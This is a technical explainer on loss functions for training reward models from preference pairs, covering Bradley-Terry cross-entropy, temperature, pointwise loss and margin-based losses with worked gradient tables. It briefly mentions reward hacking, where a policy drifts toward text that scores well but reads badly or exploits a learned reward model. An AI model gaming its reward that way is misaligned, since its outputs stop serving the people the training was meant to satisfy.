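# Loss functions for training reward models on preference pairs: cross-entropy, margin and focal losses

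## How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers use it to train language models, the networks behind chatbots. Nobody has written a formula for a helpful or tactful reply, and people cannot grade every answer that a language model produces during training. So people compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to reproduce their comparisons and then grades new answers automatically.

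Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Its developers first taught a pretrained network to answer questions, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the question-answering network to earn high scores from the reward model on about 31,000 prompts.

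The reward model learns through a loss function, a formula that determines how each comparison changes the network. Researchers have modified the standard formula to require a minimum difference between the two scores, give strong preferences more weight than weak ones, soften the labels, or focus training more on the comparisons that the network still gets wrong.

### From an annotator's choice to a score

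Suppose a language model writes two answers to a prompt that Lambert uses, a request for advice on sleeping better. One answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark room, and the other is a formatted plan with headings and numbered steps. An annotator reads both and marks a preference, often on a scale that also records its strength. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option. Most pipelines then discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.

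The label is relative. Both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and the annotator has only marked the better of the two.

Pairs can also come from rankings. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, a language model rated several answers, and the top-rated one was paired with a random lower-rated one. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from a language model are consistent but repeat the same bias throughout the data. This difference matters for any loss that either emphasizes labels the reward model rates as unlikely or discounts them as errors.

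Developers usually build a reward model from a language model they have already trained to answer questions. At the last token of the text, the network computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which it would normally use to predict the next token. The developers attach a small linear layer, the scalar head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score. The network scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, each together with the prompt, and training adjusts it to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. Most teams go through the data only once, because a second pass tends to make the network memorise the pairs.

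### The Bradley-Terry model

Training needs a rule that connects two scores to the chance that an annotator picks one answer over the other. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models output the logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. The rule then becomes

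P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here d is the reward gap, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator prefers the chosen answer. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. If the model scores the rejected answer higher, with a gap of −1, the chance is 27%.

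The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction, so training on the pairs doesn't set a common level for scores across prompts. An answer that scores 4 on a question about tax law is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a request for a poem. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the prediction from 73% to 88%.

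According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this rule holds exactly only if preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, their probability depends only on the difference in scores, and the comparisons are independent of one another. Real data often violate these conditions. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the cycle. *Mind the Gap* (2026) acknowledges that every scalar reward model has this limit, but notes that scoring still dominates the training of language models. The 36 pairs from one InstructGPT ranking are not independent either. The reward model overfit when these pairs were shuffled into the dataset individually, so its developers kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses.

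The gap between two rewards also doesn't show why a pair is close. A gap of zero can mean that every annotator is indifferent between the two responses, or that annotators have firm preferences but are evenly split.

### Loss, gradient and gradient step

A loss measures how badly the network's output fits a label. The standard loss for preference pairs is −log σ(d), called the pairwise cross-entropy loss or the Bradley-Terry loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is about 0.05 when the gap d is 3, 0.69 when it is 0, and 3.05 when it is −3. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs.

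A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable weight in the network. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a preference pair, every slope is the product of how fast the loss changes with the reward gap and how fast the gap changes with the weight. The second factor depends on the network and the text. The loss function affects only the first factor, whose absolute value is the pair's gradient magnitude. Two loss functions therefore differ in training only in the gradient magnitude they produce at each value of the gap.

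A gradient step moves each weight slightly against its slope. If a weight is 0.80, its slope is 0.5 and the learning rate (step size) is 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the weight to 0.795. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of pairs, so a pair with a gradient magnitude of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with 0.1, other things equal. A pair is easy if the current model ranks it correctly with a large gap, and hard if the model ranks it wrongly or with a gap near zero. Much of the disagreement over loss functions is about how much influence easy pairs should have relative to hard ones.

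### Two uses for the scores

The first use is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With enough optimisation, the policy can drift toward odd text that scores well but reads badly, because the score only approximates human judgement. This failure is known as reward hacking.

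Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference's probability for it. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write a certain answer. The logarithm of ten is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 that answer must earn 0.23 points of extra score to pay for itself.

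Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference's probability multiplied by e^(score/β). If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their scores differ by 1, the best policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and by 7.4 to 1 when β = 0.5. Adding a constant to all scores for the prompt still doesn't change the policy. But doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a loss function that stretches the scores can change the trained policy without changing any ranking, unless someone retunes β.

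Best-of-N selection, the second use, does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The result depends only on which answer scores highest. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user receives the first, and would still receive it if the scores were 70, 3, 5 and 2. A related method, rejection sampling, uses the highest-scoring answers as examples for further training. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

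### Direct preference optimization

Some of the evidence on pairwise losses comes from experiments that contain no separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, developers train the policy itself on preference pairs. The method rests on the exact solution above, read backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy: an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for it over the reference's, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In a reward gap the constant cancels. Putting the result into the pairwise cross-entropy loss gives

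−log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ),

where π is the policy's probability for an answer and π_ref the reference's. The expression inside σ is again a reward gap, now implied by the policy's probabilities, and a margin or a weight fits into this formula exactly as it fits into the loss of a reward model.

Results do not transfer automatically, though. The implied gap sums log-probabilities over every token, so answer length can affect it. DPO can also lower its loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning scores new answers as the policy changes. Lambert ranks DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning in the comparisons he cites, but he considers the choice of data more important than the choice of method.

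### Accuracy and RewardBench

Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random scores would get 50%. Accuracy measures only order, so a correct gap of 0.01 counts as much as a correct gap of 5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that order is the right target, and proves that, under certain conditions, a model that ranks answers as noisy annotations do will also tend to rank them in the true order. This is a good argument for best-of-N, where only the order matters, but a weaker one for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps matters too. Experiments are needed to determine whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy.

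Many comparisons of loss functions report accuracy on RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. As *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes it, the benchmark holds 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, in four categories:

| Category | What the reward model has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Chat | a good and a bad answer in general conversation |
| Chat-Hard | a great answer and a merely good one |
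| Safety | a refusal and a compliant answer to an unsafe request |
| Reasoning | a correct and an incorrect answer in mathematics or coding |

The overall score is the mean of the four category scores, so a category with few tasks counts as much as one with many. Within Reasoning, extra weight on the mathematics tasks makes them count as much as coding. When the benchmark appeared, *RewardBench* (2024) found that the top scores were low mostly in Chat-Hard and Reasoning. Most reward models did poorly when the rejected answer dealt with a related but different object, or with a slightly altered version of the question. The overall score can hide a change in these categories, so the category scores are worth comparing when two losses have similar overall scores.

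### Scalar reward models in 2025 and 2026

Scalar reward models no longer supply all the reward in a training run. Developers now tend to use a program instead when it can check the answer, by matching a numerical result or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task checkable whenever possible, since a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and gives the policy fewer weaknesses to exploit than a learned score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that scalar reward models have done little to improve language models on hard reasoning problems. But even in mathematics, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a correct answer can be written in many forms and a proof is hard to verify by rule. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness.

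For those tasks, the main alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement of an answer, often with reasons. The evidence on which is better is mixed. Lambert reports that generative models tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they generalize better to data unlike their training data. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) proposes a generative model but uses a scalar model from the Skywork series, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, as a leading baseline.

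Developers of large models mix the types. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes a blend of rule-based rewards, generative reward models and "outcome reward models". According to the report, outcome reward models give steady signals and make training efficient, but policies exploit them more easily. Researchers use the term "outcome reward model" for several designs, so it does not show which loss trained these models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers also turned to a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify.

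Some of these changed designs still use the pairwise loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes another open model, combines checkable rewards with a generative model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. It converts the generative model's verdict into a Bradley-Terry win rate, and reports training on curated preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one for scalar reward models.

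## The pairwise cross-entropy loss and its gradient

The standard loss comes from maximum likelihood, which means finding the network weights that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The Bradley-Terry model gives each choice the probability p = σ(d). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these values over all pairs.

A product of 80,000 probabilities is too small for a computer to handle comfortably. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best weights where they were. Reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, and dividing by the number of pairs, n, gives

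average loss = −(1/n) × [log σ(d₁) + log σ(d₂) + … + log σ(dₙ)].

Each pair contributes −log σ(d), the pairwise cross-entropy loss. Some papers write it as log(1 + e^(−d)), which Lambert shows is the same function. The second form makes it easier to see that the loss is close to e^(−d), and so near zero, when the gap d is large and positive. When d is large and negative, the loss is close to −d, so it grows almost linearly as d decreases.

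Lambert also points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two annotators' choices, and another gives 0.5 to both. The average probability is 0.5 for both models, but the joint probability of the two choices is 9% under the first model and 25% under the second. The second model is therefore better under maximum likelihood, because a confident mistake lowers the likelihood by a larger factor than a confident success raises it.

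### The gradient on five pairs

The slope of log(1 + e^(−d)) with respect to d is

−e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = −(1 − σ(d)) = −(1 − p).

The minus sign means that widening the gap lowers the loss. The gradient magnitude is 1 − p, which is the probability the model gave to the choice that the annotator did not make. Take five preference pairs, from one that the model ranks correctly with a wide gap to one that it ranks badly wrong:

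| Reward gap d | Probability p | Loss | Gradient magnitude 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The pair at −3 has twenty times the gradient magnitude of the pair at 3. In a batch of these five pairs, the two misranked ones would supply about two thirds of the total, and the pair at 3 less than 2%. Cross-entropy therefore already favours hard pairs heavily. Any loss meant to concentrate training on hard pairs has to improve on this, and comparing it with a loss that treats all pairs alike would overstate its benefit.

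The gradient's magnitude is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and it keeps rising as the model ranks a pair more confidently the wrong way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) fairly calls this effect "implicit hard-example mining", but wrongly says the gradient is largest for pairs with similar scores.

It never goes above 1, however. Moving a pair from −3 to −10 raises its gradient magnitude only from 0.953 to 0.99995, whereas under a squared-error loss the magnitude would keep growing with the size of the error. The ceiling limits the damage from wrong labels without removing it. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair that the model correctly separates by 3, the pair enters the batch with a gap of −3 and a gradient magnitude of 0.953. It then has as much influence as twenty correctly labelled pairs with a gap of 3. A real error by the model at −3 would have exactly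 the same gradient magnitude, since the formula contains nothing but d. (The gradient for the network's weights, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write it, multiplies this slope by a second factor that tends to be small when the two answers are similar.)

### When annotators disagree

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 75 prefer A. Let d be A's score minus B's. A label in favour of A has the loss −log σ(d), and a label in favour of B has the loss −log σ(−d), because B is then the chosen answer. The average is

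0.75 × [−log σ(d)] + 0.25 × [−log σ(−d)].

The slope of the average loss with respect to the score gap is −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p, which simplifies to p − 0.75. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at p = 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. At this gap, each of the 75 majority labels has a gradient of size 0.25 that widens the gap, and each of the 25 minority labels has a gradient of size 0.75 that narrows it, so the totals cancel.

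The average loss is 0.56 at the best gap, 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.80 at a gap of 3, so overestimating the preference for A this much gives a higher loss than scoring the answers equally. For any preference rate q between 0 and 1, the best gap is log(q/(1 − q)), so the rate can be recovered from the best gap.

Statisticians call a loss proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so exaggerating or understating a preference raises the expected loss. Cross-entropy is proper, but some reasonable-looking alternatives are not. One is to drop the logarithm and maximise the average probability the model assigns to the labels. If 75% of annotators prefer A and p is the predicted probability of that preference, the average is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. This is highest at p = 1, so the best model would predict that everybody prefers A. Another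 alternative is to minimise the number of misranked labels, but this ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A quarter of the labels contradict any positive gap, so gaps of 0.01 and 10 give the same count, and the scores carry no information about whether the majority was 75% or 99%.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) state the classical convergence result in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the number of comparisons among a fixed set of answers grows without limit, the scores that minimise cross-entropy converge to the true rewards, up to a constant. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton prove a convergence result for neural networks, which have to score answers that were not in their training data.

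Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in the gap between two scores contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and the predicted probability. The factor is about 5 at p = 0.75, 22 at p = 0.953 and 101 at p = 0.99. A small error in a probability near 1 therefore means a large error in the gap, so pairs on which almost everyone agrees give a poor estimate of its size. They conclude that annotators should compare answers of fairly similar quality.

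### When every pair has one certain label

Few preference datasets contain 100 labels for a pair. In a typical dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, and each comparison has one label. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of competing language models. The arena data they cite contain more than 1.7 million comparisons of only 130 models.

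If all the labels on a pair agree, whether there is one or a hundred, widening the score gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is optimal. With a single label, the loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The slope, −(1 − p), approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, so the gap widens more and more slowly. If training could move the gap directly, each further point would take roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

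Zhu and colleagues use an example with three options, X, Y and Z, to show how much harm this can do. X has a true reward of 1, and Y and Z have a reward of 0. Annotators compare X with Y 1,000 times but compare X with Z only once. The estimated gap between X and Y is close to the true gap of 1. In the single comparison between X and Z, the Bradley-Terry model gives Z a 27% chance of winning, even if the annotator is not careless. If Z wins, the loss is lowest when Z's score is infinitely far above X's, and a policy that maximises the score will choose Z.

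A neural network usually has some protection against widening score gaps because it computes all its scores with the same weights, so it cannot widen one gap without changing others. While it is learning patterns that many pairs share, similar pairs with opposite labels limit the gaps, much as the 25 dissenting annotators did. Once the network begins to memorise individual pairs, each label is effectively certain and the gaps widen.

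This helps explain why most teams stop after one epoch, or one pass through the training data. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They sampled the preference labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by a larger reward model. With the standard loss, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs. Zhu and colleagues also note that InstructGPT's developers reported a rise in test loss after a single epoch.

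Overfitting can make a reward model's probabilities worse well before it makes the ranking worse, so a rising test loss does not have to mean a worse ranking. If a model ranks seven of ten held-out pairs correctly with a gap of 1 and three wrongly with a gap of −1, its average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every score, the average loss rises to 0.95 because the three mistakes are now much more confident, but accuracy is still 70%. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, offers some support. In one analysis, it trained reward models for five epochs and found no significant fall in evaluation accuracy.

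Zhu and colleagues also explain why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, an answer's score after one gradient step is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-option example, this difference would be about +462 for X, about −462 for Y, and either +1 or −1 for Z. X therefore scores highest whichever way Z's only comparison went. However, the gaps between scores now depend on how often annotators compared the answers, and may still be far from the true gaps.

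One epoch is a sensible default, but recent work has weakened the case for treating it as a rule. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that eight of the eighteen best models its developers trained were trained for two epochs, and that extra epochs did not inherently hurt the policies trained later. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two epochs of training on about 80,000 pairs filtered for quality. How soon a second epoch becomes harmful presumably depends on the data, the learning rate and the size of the network.

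### Dividing the gap by a temperature

Some developers divide the reward gap by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid. The loss becomes −log σ(d/T), and its gradient magnitude is (1/T) × (1 − σ(d/T)). For the five pairs this gives:

| Reward gap d | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (standard) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.269 | 0.189 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
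| −1 | 1.762 | 0.731 | 0.311 |
| −3 | 1.995 | 0.953 | 0.409 |

The upper limit on the gradient magnitude is now 1/T. A lower temperature also increases the gradient on hard pairs relative to easy ones. At T = 0.5, the pair at −3 has about 400 times the gradient magnitude of the pair at 3, compared with 4.5 times at T = 2.

Changing the temperature T mostly changes the units of the scores. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the best score gap is T × log 3, which is 0.55 at T = 0.5 and 2.20 at T = 2. A model trained with T = 2 can make exactly the same predictions as a standard one by doubling all its scores, which the scalar head can do easily. The temperature does affect the path of training, because it changes how large the steps are and how sharply the loss separates pairs before the scores have adjusted. Liu and colleagues, unsurprisingly, saw almost no difference in their overall RewardBench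 score. A developer who then trains a policy would still have to retune β to match the new units.

### Cross-entropy on single answers

The word "cross-entropy" by itself is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues list a loss under that name alongside the Bradley-Terry loss, and the two are different functions. Theirs is

−[log σ(chosen score) + log(1 − σ(rejected score))].

This is a pointwise loss. It treats every answer as a separate classification problem, with chosen answers labeled "good" and rejected ones "bad", and does not use the reward gap. Chosen and rejected scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same gap as scores of 102 and 101, so the pairwise loss is 0.31 for both pairs. The pointwise loss is 0.95 for the first pair and about 101 for the second, because under this loss a score of 101 means that the rejected answer is almost certainly good. The gradients also differ. With scores of 2 and 1,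 the pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up with a gradient of magnitude 0.12 and the rejected answer's score down with one of magnitude 0.73, while the pairwise loss gives a magnitude of 0.27 for each.

Because preference labels are relative, the pointwise loss labels one answer in a pair as bad even when both are correct. An answer that loses to one competitor and beats another gets one label of each kind. Sun and colleagues interpret the pointwise score as an estimate, on the log scale, of how likely an answer is to win against a random opponent. This is a usable measure of quality, but it depends on the answers being compared, so a mediocre answer will look good if the dataset mostly pairs it with poor ones.

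Pointwise cross-entropy is the natural choice when labels are absolute. Lambert uses the term "outcome reward model" for a network trained on such labels. The developer knows whether a solution is correct, and the network learns to predict that label at every token. He warns that some papers use the same name for a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Such a model is still a Bradley-Terry reward model if its loss is −log σ(d).

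### Does a reward model need probabilities?

The case for the standard cross-entropy loss is fairly strong. It follows from an explicit model of how people choose, and it adds no hyperparameters. Its gradient gives more weight to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, up to a fixed limit. With enough labels, the reward model learns the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

The last of these advantages depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right, and Sun and colleagues set out its assumptions. Every answer must have a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases must follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, and its spread must be the same for all prompts and pairs. A gap of 1 between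 two true values would then mean that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-valued answer, whether they are judging a proof or a poem, which is hard to believe. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives the Thurstone model, in which the same gap implies a different preference rate.

A wrong assumption can also make the model rank answers in the wrong order, even when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), with numbers added here for illustration, annotators prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5%, and B to C 62.2%. A should clearly come first. No three scores fit all these rates, because the first two imply that B and C are equally good. If the dataset contains the same number of comparisons for each pair, minimising cross-entropy gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because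 the fitted scores have to reproduce each answer's total number of wins, and B wins so often against C. Such rates can arise when annotators distinguish some pairs more sharply than others.

Sun and colleagues argue that ranking responses correctly is enough for optimising a policy. If so, accurate probabilities are a harder target than the task demands, and a simple classifier trained with a pointwise loss might do just as well.

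With a KL penalty, a reward model that ranks answers correctly can still produce the wrong policy. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the best policy under those scores produces the third answer more than 99.9% of the time. An exaggerated gap like this weakens the effect of the KL penalty on one prompt but not on others, so retuning β, which applies to every prompt, cannot correct it.

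Sun and colleagues tested their proposal with best-of-500 selection. They trained small reward models on fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. A gold reward model supplied the labels, with error rates between 5% and 38%. Over more than 12,000 runs, pointwise classifiers generally picked better answers than models trained with the pairwise loss, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

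The simulated annotators in these runs followed the Bradley-Terry rule, so the pairwise loss's weaker results cannot be due to a false assumption about how people choose. Yet when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model on their filtered pairs, training with the pointwise loss gave a far lower RewardBench score than training with the pairwise loss. Cleaner labels may explain part of this reversal, but the two experiments also differ in the kind of network, the data and the test, and neither separates the effects of these differences.

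## Additive margins: requiring a minimum gap

The standard loss treats a pair with a gap of 1 in the same way whether the chosen answer was slightly better or far better. A developer who wants wider gaps can subtract a number m, the additive margin, from the reward gap before applying the sigmoid:

−log σ(d − m).

With m = 3, a pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tied pair under the standard loss. The margin can be constant across the dataset or set separately for each pair. In Lambert's example, an annotator grades the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 5 − 2 = 3.

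"Minimum gap" is a loose description, because the loss falls smoothly as the gap d widens, both below the margin m and above it.

### The gradient at a margin of 3

The margin shifts the loss curve to the right by m. The slope of the shifted loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d − m)), and since 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x), the gradient magnitude is σ(m − d). For the same five pairs as before, m = 3 gives:

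| Reward gap d | Standard loss | Margin of 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.9 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 1.3 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.05 |

The ratio in the last column is (1 + e^d) / (1 + e^(d − m)). For badly misranked pairs, both exponentials are close to zero, so the ratio is almost 1. For very easy pairs, it approaches e^m, which is about 20 for a margin of 3.

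Every pair therefore gets a larger gradient, but the proportional increase is largest for easy pairs. In a batch of these five, the pair at 3 now supplies 12% of the total gradient instead of 2%, and the two misranked pairs' share falls from 67% to 46%. Common optimisers largely cancel a uniform increase in gradient size, so this change in relative weight matters more than the larger total. A constant margin moves weight toward pairs the model already ranks correctly, whereas a focal factor such as (1 − p)^γ moves weight away from them.

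A margin of m = 3 increases the gradient much more for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by 1 or 2 points than for misranked pairs, whose gradients were already near the maximum. The usual explanation is that a margin directs training to hard pairs. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue this in *APLOT*, because the gradient magnitude is at least 0.5 whenever the gap is below m. Their derivation is right, but many of the pairs below the margin are ones the model already ranks correctly.

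A margin also reduces the relative influence of wrong labels. Under the standard loss, a mislabelled pair with a reward gap of −3 has twenty times the influence of a correctly labelled pair with a gap of 3. With a margin of 3, it has twice the influence.

### What happens to preference rates

Return to the 100 annotators, 75 of whom prefer A to B. With a constant margin, the average loss is lowest where the pull of the majority equals that of the minority:

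0.75 × σ(3 − d) = 0.25 × σ(3 + d).

The solution is a gap of about 3.70, compared with 1.10 under the standard loss. Anyone who puts 3.70 through the sigmoid would conclude that 98% of annotators prefer A. Other preference rates give:

| Share preferring A | Best gap, standard loss | Best gap, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.08 |
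| 95% | 2.94 | 5.89 |

A larger majority still has a wider gap, but the margin stretches the gaps unevenly. The gap for a 60% majority grows almost sixfold, while the gap for a 95% majority only doubles. Dividing all scores by a constant can undo a change of temperature, but not this uneven stretching. Someone who knows m can still recover the preference rate from a gap with the equation above, provided that every pair had the same margin.

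Even that fails once several answers share a prompt. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 90% prefer A to C. Under the standard loss, the best score gaps are consistent, since 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. With the margin, the best gaps are 3.70, 3.70 and 5.08. No three scores can produce all of these, because the first two gaps add up to 7.40, even though the data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

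### Hinge loss and squared error

Two other losses use a margin without the sigmoid. The hinge loss is max(0, m − d), so a pair contributes nothing once its gap reaches m. Margin mean squared error is (d − m)², which treats m as a target. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, point out that two methods for training a policy directly on preference pairs, SLiC and IPO, rest on these ideas: SLiC uses a hinge loss with a fixed margin, and IPO fits the implied gap to a fixed value. With m = 3, the gradient magnitudes are:

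| Reward gap d | Cross-entropy with margin | Hinge | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.047 | 0 | 6, narrowing the gap |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.953 | 1 | 6 |
| −1 | 0.982 | 1 | 8 |
| −3 | 0.998 | 1 | 12 |

The hinge loss treats the margin as a literal minimum gap. Every pair below the margin contributes a gradient of the same size, and pairs above it contribute none, so the model doesn't keep widening the gap when a label is certain. However, the scores lose all information about the size of a majority. Suppose the margin is 3 and 75% of annotators prefer A. Each point of extra gap below the margin lowers the average loss by 0.75 through the majority's labels and raises it by 0.25 through the minority's, so the best gap is exactly 3, as it would be with a majority of 51% or 99%.

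With squared error, the best gap still reflects the preference rate. It is m × (2q − 1), where q is the share preferring A, so with m = 3, a 75% preference gives a gap of 1.5 and 95% gives 2.7. But the loss also penalises a pair for exceeding the margin. If a much better answer scores 6 points above a bad one, the loss pulls their scores together as hard as it pushes tied scores apart. A single target for all pairs is also inconsistent across three answers: if A scores 3 above B and B scores 3 above C, then A must score 6 above C, but the target is again 3. The gradient grows without limit as the gap moves away from the target, so a confidently misranked pair, including one with a wrong label, can dominate a batch.

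### Why a margin might help at all

The classical argument for margins comes from support vector machines, classifiers of the 1990s that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wide margins tend to reduce overfitting. Chittepu and colleagues prove a related bound for reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed inputs. With high probability, the share of new pairs that such a model misranks is at most the sum of three terms: the average margin loss in training divided by log 2, a term for the model's flexibility, and a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. For a constant margin the flexibility term is

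2ΛR / (m√n),

where n is the number of pairs, R limits the size of the inputs and Λ limits the size of the weights. Doubling m halves this term, at the price of a higher training loss.

The argument holds only if there is a real limit on Λ. If the weights can double, every gap can double too, and the flexibility term returns to its old size. A large neural network has roughly this freedom, because its scalar head can scale up all scores at once. Training can then meet the margin partly by scaling up the scores, without separating good answers from bad ones any more accurately. Whether a margin improves accuracy in practice has to be tested experimentally.

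### Llama 2: margins from annotators' ratings

The best-known experiment comes from Meta's technical report on its 2023 chat models, *Llama 2* (2023). Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators marked the better answer and rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale. Meta's developers turned the rating into a margin, so that the reward model would learn wider gaps for answers that differed more. They tried two schedules:

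| Rating | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 |

Unlike a constant margin, these schedules add information about how clear each preference is. At a gap of 1, the large schedule gives gradient magnitudes of 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, from the clearest rating to the vaguest. Without margins, all four would be 0.27. At the same gap, training therefore pushes the scores apart more strongly for clear preferences than for doubtful ones.

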